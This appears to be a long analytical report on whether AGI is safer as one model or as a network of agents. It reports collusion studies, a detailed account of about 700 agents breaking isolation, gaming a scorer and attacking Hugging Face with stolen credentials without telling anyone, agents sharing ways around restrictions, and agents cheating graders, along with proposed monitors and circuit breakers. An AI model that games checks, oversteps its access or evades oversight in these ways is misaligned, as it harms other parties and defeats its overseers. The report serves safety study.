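| Mythos Preview | 59 | 84 | 3 | 4 |

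On the sepsis task, the reorganised team did better than the single agent with four of the five models. This is the clearest case in these experiments of several agents behaving better than one, but the team also had more reminders about safety. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore ran single agents with two extra sentences that made them responsible for the safety of what they built. The reorganised teams scored near the top of the range for single agents with and without those sentences, so a reminder may have helped a single agent as much as reorganisation helped a team. In the consultancy, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough for an Opus 4.1 team to score higher on ethics than a single agent.

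The sepsis score also rewards caution more than good judgement. A program that treats every patient gets a perfect safety score while costing $4,000 per patient, four times the budget. Some of the improvement may therefore come from meeting one of the client's two goals better and the other worse, which a hospital with limited beds might not want.

The safety lead works because one agent can see the whole project and act on it, as a single agent can from the start. A company can easily appoint a safety lead in its own team of copies. In a mixed ecosystem, where agents have different owners, nobody has the authority to let one owner's agent rewrite the work of another's.

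### Collusion and conformity

Agents that work for competing owners can also collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message one another, and that GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The collusion was often incompetent, since the more frequently sellers colluded, the less profit they made overall.

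*Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which collusion appeared in 94% of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents openly agreed to collude, and sometimes one agent privately relaxed the rule. The researchers were studying how collusion emerges, so the 94% figure may be a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere. The paper also cites simulated markets in which telling agents not to collude didn't reliably stop them, but enforcing the rule worked. Similarly, in the sepsis teams, telling every coder to look after safety did less than giving one coder the power to do so.

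However, collusion can be easy to disrupt. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes experiments in which agents repeatedly set prices. Three agents that took future profits into account raised prices by 36%, but four raised them by 11% and five by 3%. Differences between agents also reduced collusion. Prices rose by 10% when such an agent was paired with one that considered only immediate profit, and by 2% when it was paired with an older kind of learning program. Two language models of different sizes still raised prices by 21%. This supports Drexler's view that varied agents find it harder to collude, provided they differ in their goals or how they learn, since a difference in size had much less effect.

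Groups can also go wrong when there is no one to collude against. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models were more willing to endorse directly harming someone for the greater good when they discussed moral dilemmas in groups than when they responded alone. The shift appeared in models with different training data and architectures, so a mixed group would not necessarily avoid it. The researchers thought some reasons for the shift were easier to defend than others, but testing the models individually would not have revealed it.

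### When agents correct one another

Debate gives agents a reason to find fault with one another, which the colleagues in a consultancy lacked. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) summarises research in which weak models judged stronger models' answers. When the stronger models had information the judge lacked, debate generally led to more truthful answers than a consultation did. The judges are in much the same position as people supervising an AI that knows more than they do, so this is some of the more encouraging evidence for using several agents.

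A debate can still settle on the wrong answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies agents that agree too early, ignore corrections or express unjustified confidence. It recommends outside validation and human oversight where mistakes would have serious consequences. Mixing models also brings in participants that the owner may not be able to trust. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studied debates with one malicious member and does not call mixed panels either safe or unsafe in general.

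Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI reviewers are much more likely to miss another AI's cheating unless someone tells them to look for it and what kind to expect. Agents that cheated and exaggerated accomplished less, but their work looked better to the reviewers. This may help explain why adding reviewers did so little for Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. But some of those reviewers were told to look for safety problems, so better instructions would probably solve only part of the problem.

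### How far the tests bear on AGI

The finding that aligned agents can form a misaligned group carries over easily to AGI, because a few examples are enough to support it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that a group might also be hard to correct or monitor even if each of its members is not.

The size of the gap between teams and single agents varies from one model to the next. On the sepsis task, it shrank with one Claude model and was large again in later ones, and it shows no clear trend across tasks. Extrapolating from five models by one developer to AGI would be guesswork. A more capable model might notice that a colleague's formula promotes false news, or it might follow its own narrow instructions even more faithfully.

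The tests may also overstate how well a single agent would do. In Shen and colleagues' software projects, each program had only four to six files, which one agent can keep in view. An AGI would work on much larger projects. Over months of work, a single agent relying on notes and summaries might lose track of an ethical limit, much as a team does when its agents pass work to each other, though neither study tested this.

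A developer that ran many cooperating copies of a single AGI would have the same kind of team that did badly in these comparisons. The single-AGI path would mainly let the developer finish aligning one model before having to align a group.

The evidence on a patchwork AGI is even more limited. The consultants and coders shared a goal and ran on one model, unlike the members of a patchwork. The pricing experiments are closer to a patchwork, and variety helped in them, but setting a price is much simpler than most of what such agents would do.

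The results so far favour a single agent over an ordinary team on the same model, at least among Claude models, and suggest that a company could remove much of the difference by reorganising its team. They do not measure what a developer would give up in return. Measuring that would require comparing teams and single agents on equal budgets, using tasks that are not designed to make effectiveness and ethics conflict, so that a team could do better on both.

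## What large agent runs in the world have shown

The teams in the controlled comparisons had at most about a hundred agents, which worked for minutes or hours on tasks that researchers chose. Two runs at OpenAI in 2026 were far larger than any controlled test. In July, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, OpenAI deliberately set about 10,000 agents to work on a famous problem in mathematics. Nobody designed either run as an experiment on teamwork, which makes them hard to interpret.

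### How isolated agents became a team

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the July attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

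OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks noticed that it could leave messages for other agents in an internal system they all used, and it asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by July 13 the total had passed 70,000 messages and files. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

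No person gave these agents roles. About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

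The agents also made up rules as they went. An agent could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Some set up personal mailboxes when the board became crowded, and some began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a countdown before taking over the job of a teammate that had gone silent, and the teammate later returned and thanked it. Another proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

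Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that an agent stops running when it submits its work, so it never sees how the scorer treats the submission. A group can learn about the scorer from members that finish early, and many agents risked failing their own tasks to provide this information. Others pressured reluctant volunteers by arguing that one agent's loss would save hundreds. The group's ability to learn about the scorer is a gain in capability as well as speed, but a narrow one, because it depends on the rules of the test.

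OpenAI launched many single agents here, and some of them formed a team, though OpenAI had not chosen to run one. A developer on the single-model route could therefore end up with a multi-agent system that it did not design and has never tested.

### What the agents wanted, and which of them objected

The agents were trying to pass tasks they could not solve honestly. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without using the specified flaw. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject answers obtained another way. As far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past the supposed check. Nearly all of them had started from the same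 model and the same paper, and adding more agents did not correct the mistake.

They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped its data would reveal how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI classifiers examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. (An agent could have several motives, and nobody checked the classifications closely.)

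The transcripts show that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical. Early press coverage gave a milder picture. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not have thought of this as cheating. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The transcripts do support his point about intent, since the agents showed little interest in doing damage.

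These doubts seldom changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack grew soon took part. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused altogether because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. The clearest case of restraint involved a smaller step. An agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering.

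No agent told a person what was happening. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting such behaviour. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, which resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues suspected in their coding teams. Others treated the board as the authority to report to. Seeing other agents take part may have made things worse. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

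### How people found out

OpenAI had several warnings. According to its technical report on the incident, agents were already communicating through the same internal system in May. On July 4, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, investigated, and moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the agents' messages. It approved new experiments on July 7, and by the following evening the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

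Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it did not know which model was behind them. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

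A team of copies with one owner should be easy to halt, but only if the owner knows it needs halting. In this case, a different company, which had its own reasons to monitor its systems, detected the intrusion and announced it. This somewhat supports Naam's view that independent parties make good checks.

The attack is also discouraging for Ngo's hope that overseers could read the messages that members of a group send each other. The July messages were abbreviated but mostly in English, and they were stored on OpenAI's own system, yet there is no sign that anyone used them to stop the attack. Even afterwards, three people could not read them all, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, which cost about $400,000 in credits. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also one of the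 two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Training models to cooperate

OpenAI had been trying to make its models work together. In June 2025, Noam Brown compared AI models to cavemen, because each worked alone with nothing like a civilisation to draw on. At its developer conference that year, OpenAI still presented multi-agent systems as formal hierarchies. It later trained some models alongside other agents. Brown told an interviewer that watching these models start to talk to one another gave him his strongest sense of approaching AGI since the first reasoning models. Understanding AI reports that he attributes the progress mainly to models becoming more general and powerful, and that he has not said what else changed.

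This training may help explain why the agents in July treated requests from strangers on the board much like instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out to Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The explanation is plausible but untested. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the research model from the published account. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after an incident, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

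If the explanation is right, agents' readiness to help each other is useful for a team's work but dangerous when the team is doing something wrong. Developers would have to teach agents when to refuse each other, which is harder than teaching them to cooperate because a refusal usually hurts the team's work in the short run.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. There is a $1 million Millennium Prize for proving whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must always stay smooth under these equations. OpenAI's agents produced a proof that it need not stay smooth. With a suitable smooth force acting on it, a vortex can spiral inwards and speed up without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

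OpenAI organised much of the agents' work in this run. On September 1, it assigned separate groups of agents to every open Millennium problem, and told some of the Navier–Stokes groups to look for a proof of smoothness and others for a disproof. It also gave the groups some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

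| | July: Hugging Face | September: Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 1,200 on the board, 700 in the attack | About 10,000 |
| Duration | About 5 days | 88 hours |
| Messages, excluding files | About 63,000 | 2.7 million |
| Messages per agent | About 50 | About 270 |
| Who organised the work | The agents | OpenAI between groups, the agents within them |

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 13 million each. At GPT-5.6 Sol's list price of $30 per million tokens written, this would cost $3.9 million. That fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned to reporters, although the unreleased model may cost more to run and the estimate excludes the tokens the agents read. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, so more than half went to problems other than Navier–Stokes.

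### How far people have verified the proof

After the agents had finished, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and check a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. Shortly after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that nobody had verified the result independently and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted it. Two weeks later, the mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages.

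A further problem emerged in October. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean version and the written paper do not contain the same argument. They explain how this can happen with a small example. Take the statement that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The inequality is true because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1) and neither factor is negative. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors. Lean correctly accepted this proof, but that did not show whether the user's original argument was valid.

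In one step, the Navier–Stokes paper claims to control m derivatives of one function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean code uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker claim in a somewhat different way. In another step, both the bound and the reasoning differ between the paper and the code. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say the paper needs the same scrutiny from experts as any other. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. By early November, a computer had confirmed the theorem, but mathematicians were still working through the written argument.

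The same difficulty has come up since. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said on November 10 that it was satisfied. It had checked that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

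People can rely on such results without following them, as long as someone has stated the theorem correctly, because Lean is very hard to fool. Most work has no such checker, so a 1,147-page business plan or security review would leave its readers much less certain. The July agents also showed how much effort a group may put into deceiving a checker it thinks it can beat.

### How much the numbers mattered

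Brown gives the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, and he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 of them. According to Understanding AI, he thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI has not tested this because such runs are expensive.

His opinion carries some weight because he works on multi-agent AI and has no obvious reason to play down its role. But the percentage is hard to interpret. If neither one copy of the new model nor 10,000 copies of an older model could have found the proof in any useful time, both the new model and the team were necessary, and there is no natural way to divide the credit between them.

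Ord's estimate of the parallelisation exponent, λ, gives a rough idea of how much time the team saved. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 agents work 100 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed 8,800 hours, or about a year. If λ is 0.7, it would have needed about six years. A team of 1,000 would have taken between 12 and 18 days instead of less than four. These figures assume that a single agent could have found the proof eventually, which nobody knows. They also assume that Ord's range, which he estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, applies to a stronger model and a much larger team.

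Other people were also close. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but did this in his spare time, had just solved three related problems with the help of an AI model. Buckmaster said the work had taken about a month. According to Understanding AI, he also said that OpenAI had used the same broad approach, which almost nobody else was pursuing. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Mathematicians had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The 10,000 agents may therefore have brought the result forward by months rather than decades.

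Large teams may be particularly well suited to problems where the ideas already exist and somebody has to carry them out. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme from the 1980s by the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban, which had no obvious obstacle but was extremely complicated. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. Copies of one model should be more useful for this kind of work than for a problem like Trammell's example of quantum mechanics, where the ideas were still missing. OpenAI's proof does not confirm this, because Mint credits it to an unreleased model and gives no number of agents.

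### Agents that misbehaved without a team

Agents also break rules outside large teams. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. An OpenAI model also posted material on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, against its instructions. As far as anyone has said, these incidents did not stem from the July board. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described other incidents involving the institute as separate from the attack.

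The July attack began with agents acting alone. The agent that founded the board was already looking for a way around its task before it contacted anyone, and so were many of the agents that later found its messages. The group gave them a common project and made each agent's discoveries available to all the others, but it did not create the wish to cheat.

Sharing makes rare behaviour much more important. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would find a way past its restrictions and use it. A developer that tests a single agent will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

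1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

If the agents really are isolated, the damage is limited to one bad run. But on the July board, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and immediately posted them where hundreds of others could use them. One agent refused to take part, but this protected nobody because the others could carry out the attack without it.

The institute's 10 runs in 122 are a rate of about 8% for that set of tests. There is no comparable rate for the July attack. Dividing the 700 attackers by the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched would give a low rate, while dividing by the agents active on the board would give a very high one. Both rates depend on how many agents happened to find the messages. People also learned of this case because it harmed another company, and similar behaviour that harmed no one might have passed unnoticed. The attack does show that hundreds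 of current agents can organise a harmful project without a person directing them. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

Neither run shows how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from the strength of the model. In both cases OpenAI used unreleased models that were unusually persistent or capable, and nobody gave one copy of the Navier–Stokes model the same problem and the same 130 billion tokens. The July run allows a partial comparison because most of its agents never used the board, though Wijk and colleagues studied only those that did. Researchers could count how many of the agents that had impossible tasks but found no messages attacked an outside system on their own. This comparison would be imperfect because the agents that found the board tended to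 be already looking for a way to cheat. A cleaner test would give copies of one model the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment, let a random half of them communicate, and compare how often each half broke the rules.

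## Safeguards proposed for each route, and how soon they could be ready

A slower route to AGI can be the more dangerous one if its safeguards take longer to build than the AGI does. Suppose the single-model route needs five years and its safeguards four, while the multi-agent route needs eight years and its safeguards ten. Only the multi-agent route would leave people unprotected, for two years. Nobody has real figures for this comparison, but developers already use several of the safeguards designed for a single model, while most of those designed for a network of agents are still proposals.

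### Four layers of defence for a network

Tomašev and colleagues call their proposal for the multi-agent route, the fullest so far, distributional AGI safety. They do not expect any single measure to be enough, so they combine four layers: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The combination works only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. This may be hard to arrange because several layers rely on AI judges or monitors, which could run on the same models as the agents they watch.

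Under the market design, agents would trade inside a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Complete isolation would be safest, but it would stop the agents from doing anything useful for people outside. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a few monitored gates, with people approving important actions. They admit that any gate could leak and that agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people approving their actions. OpenAI's agents found such a leak in June 2026, when they used read-only internet access to post on an obscure German wiki. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 18,000 posts in which the agents pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions.

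The market would also make harmful behaviour expensive. Safety checks take time and computation, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay more for agents with a safety certificate. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% repetition would pay a high fee, because the repetition makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. A tiny tax on each interaction would discourage spam. But at a tenth of a cent per message, the July agents would have paid only about $63 for their 63,000 messages, and the Navier–Stokes run would have cost OpenAI another $2,700. A tax high enough to stop a determined group would also burden a lot of useful work.

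Before entering the market, each agent would have to show that it resists attacks, stays within its own sandbox and stops when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping one agent is harder in a network, because it may have passed parts of its job to other agents, which overseers also have to find. Today's agents would probably not qualify. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which combined attacks on agents succeeded 84.3% of the time on average. Current models may do better, but Tomašev and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully contain an individual agent.

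Monitors would watch the whole network for collusion, concentrations of computing power and sudden bursts of activity, and independent human overseers would have the authority to intervene. The regulatory layer covers what the market cannot enforce, including liability, insurance and international rules. Tomašev and colleagues take company law as a model because it can hold a firm responsible without identifying which employee caused the harm. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them, which would keep those agents out of the market.

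### One purchase, from identity check to emergency stop

In the financial-report example, a coordinating agent pays another firm's agent to read company filings. Under the DeepMind proposal, the reading agent first presents a cryptographic identifier, which a central directory links to its legal owner. Any helper it creates is linked to the same owner. The reading agent's registered role lets it open filings but not, for instance, make payments.

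The coordinator then checks the reader's reputation, which is based on its past work. The reputation system has to stop owners from using fake customers to boost their agents' reputations, and guard against agents that behave well until they get a large job and then misbehave. For important jobs, the reader also deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it was malicious or negligent.

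The less often the overseer catches cheating, the larger the bond has to be. Suppose the reader can save $10 by skipping half the filings, and the overseer catches 5% of such cases. The expected penalty is 5% of the bond, so the bond has to exceed $200 to make cheating unprofitable. That is more than twelve times the $16 cost of the reading with the cheaper model. If the overseer caught half the cases, a bond of just over $20 would be enough.

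A smart contract, a program that releases payment when certain conditions are met, can confirm that the figures arrived and that the reader stayed within its computing limit, but not that the revenue figure is right. An AI judge would have to check that figure, and a malicious filing might contain text designed to mislead both the judge and the reader.

A ledger records each step. Every entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of fingerprints after it. Investigators could trace a wrong figure in the report back to the agent that supplied it. But the ledger preserves only what was entered, and somebody still has to read it. OpenAI's systems also stored the July agents' messages, but that did not stop the attack.

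If the filing contains hidden instructions that spread from agent to agent, an automatic halt, or circuit breaker, would detect the unusual traffic and start with mild measures, such as higher fees or a limit on the reader's messages. If these failed, it could pause all non-essential activity until overseers understood the problem. It would have to act quickly. If one agent is compromised at first and the number doubles each round, a halt after 10 rounds leaves about 1,000 compromised agents, and a halt after 15 rounds leaves about 33,000.

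Capable agents would probably learn to stay just below any fixed trigger, so Tomašev and colleagues want to keep the triggers secret and vary them. But secrecy may also give agents a reason to attack. The July agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about a hidden check that apparently did not exist.

### How to test a network for AGI

Testers can give a single model a broad set of tasks, but a network of agents has no obvious boundary, and its owners may never have agreed to take part in a test. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents settle into an "intelligence core", a stable group that exchanges a lot of information. A sudden jump in ability would be more worrying if the group were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

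A direct test would give the same tasks to each agent alone and to the group, then count the tasks that only the group can solve. Testers could not try every group, because 20 agents can form more than a million different groups. A map of which agents actually work together would show them which groups to test. They would have to keep updating the map, since owners can copy or delete agents and agents can create others to act for them.

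The proposal does not specify how many kinds of task a network must master before it counts as AGI, and observers already disagree. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* claims a distributed superintelligence is already here, because models and agents collectively have abilities that no single model does. That would satisfy only half of Tomašev and colleagues' criterion, which also requires the network to cover enough cognitive domains for general intelligence. A regulator could not base a legal duty to pause on a threshold this vague. A trend might be more useful, such as a doubling within a few months in the length of tasks that only groups can finish.

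### What does not exist yet

Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need to be developed, and they want researchers to begin with prototypes of small, controllable markets. They also point out that identity directories and emergency stops need some central authority. If a powerful company, or the patchwork AGI itself, captured that authority, it could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. Better engineering may not solve this problem.

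Ruan tries to fill in part of the design by giving separate bodies the power to set agents' rules, carry out their work and judge the results. His working paper comes from a foundation that is developing a blockchain for this purpose, and its case study of cross-border payments is an untested design exercise. The paper shows that engineers can specify such a system in detail, but getting thousands of firms to adopt it would take much more.

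In December 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported a DeepMind plan for patchwork AGI in *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* ("Google DeepMind scientists propose preparing a defence against collective superintelligence"). The article gives no title or link for its source but names Tomašev and Osindero among five authors. *Distributional AGI Safety* also has five authors, including both of them, and contains the same hypothesis and nearly all the same safeguards. It is the most likely source, perhaps in a revised version, since its current text cites work from 2026, but the source could also be a new essay based on it. In November, iXBT had covered Genewein (2026), *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, where Google researchers publish their own views.

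The plan in the article adds little to the safeguards, which it groups under detection, containment and accountability instead of in four layers. But the article discusses the obstacles more openly. The 2025 paper called for identifiers that nobody could forge, whereas according to the article, the scientists admit that people can copy and forge them. They also admit that monitoring every interaction may cost too much and that the necessary infrastructure does not exist at the required scale. They see no convincing evidence yet of a network with the breadth of general intelligence, and accept that AGI may still arrive as a single model.

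The work of monitoring agents could grow quickly. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), iXBT's summary of Genewein's essay, gives a cautious estimate that the number of available agents could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030. The number of possible pairs would then grow about a millionfold. Most pairs would never interact, but the work of checking a fixed share of interactions could still grow much faster than the number of agents.

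### What developers already do with a single model

Alignment training is the most established safeguard for a single model. Usually, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers replace part of the human feedback with judgements by an AI that follows written principles, and others reward sound steps of reasoning as well as good final answers. Each agent in the multi-agent route needs these methods too.

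Safeguards that rely on training are widely used but far from reliable. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. Training against one fault may also cause another. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that this was caused by training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

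Developers add monitoring as a safeguard. Google DeepMind (2025) wants monitors to detect when they are unsure whether an action is safe, and then to reject the action or flag it for review. Monitors can also check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, as long as developers do not train models in ways that make the reasoning misleading.

Developers test what a model can do before releasing it, including whether it could help with serious cyberattacks. These tests are much easier to run on one model than on a network. But the July attack happened during such a test, mostly with a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Rules that apply only at release would have come too late, so developers also need safeguards for training and testing.

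Outside evaluators could help if they work inside the company while it is building the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has since announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. The investigators of the July attack arrived after the damage was done. Embedded evaluators could see warning signs earlier, provided the company shows them its internal models and lets them publish their findings.

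A safety case uses this evidence to support each step of an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. For a weak model, the developer may only have to show that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries. That argument would not work for AGI, so the developer would have to show instead that the model would not try, or that other safeguards would stop it.

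If Christiano is right about the available fixes, developers do not yet have good evidence that a model would not attempt forbidden actions, so much of the safety case would rest on monitoring. A safety case for one copy does not cover a large team, because more copies can make more attempts. A monitor that catches 99% of forbidden actions may be adequate if a model attempts one a year, but if 10,000 copies attempt one each, about 100 will succeed.

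### What one developer can stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their agents' break-ins. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

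OpenAI went further in September, after another agent got around network restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December.

The pauses show that one company can stop training, testing or use without anyone else's permission. They were also short, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's calls to slow down could become "performative restraint", because developers still largely define the risks and the terms on which outsiders examine them. Embedded evaluators could make a pause easier to verify.

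Developers also have to notice a problem before they can stop. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A pause by one developer also does not stop its rivals. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Google released four new versions of Gemini in the months before December.

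In a mixed ecosystem, each owner can pause only its own agents, and each has a reason to wait for the others to pause theirs first.

At present, nobody could reliably stop a large mixed ecosystem of agents. The developers of the underlying models have more power to do so than most owners, because they can cut off access. If 80% of the agents in a network depended on three companies, those companies could stop most of it by acting together, at least until the owners switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. RAND describes these models as already widely distributed and largely uncontrolled, and argues that rules for frontier developers cannot deal with the risks they pose. Governments could order data centres to shut agents down, but only within their own borders, which is why Tomašev and colleagues want international rules that leave no safe havens.

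### Whether parallel agents speed up safety work as much

Agents that speed up AI research could also work on safety, but so far the clearer claims are about capability. According to Mathur, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credits the recent leap in Gemini's abilities to AI models that help build their successors.

Some safety work should be just as easy to divide among many agents. Thousands of them can attack a model in different ways or each read a different transcript. Other safety work is harder to divide because agents have no reliable way to score their results. Agents trying to make a small model train faster can compare training times, but on a test of honesty, a model that has learned to deceive may score as well as an honest one.

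A Google DeepMind experiment shows how this could go wrong. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes 100 agents working on unproven mathematical conjectures, with a shared message board and a rule against fooling the grader. Within an hour, some found a way to cheat, and the method quickly spread through the group. One agent found a trick that turned unsolved conjectures into trivially true statements. Cheating in safety research might be harder to spot, because there is no equivalent of a proof checker for claims that a model is honest.

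But other agents then audited the fraudulent proofs, warned their peers, organised boycotts and proposed repairs to the checking system, without human prompting. The researchers concluded that developers should give agents open, monitored channels and penalties that increase with repeated offences, because agents without a legitimate channel tend to create hidden ones. The experiment is encouraging for the use of agents as auditors, although the cheating had spread before other agents began to resist it.

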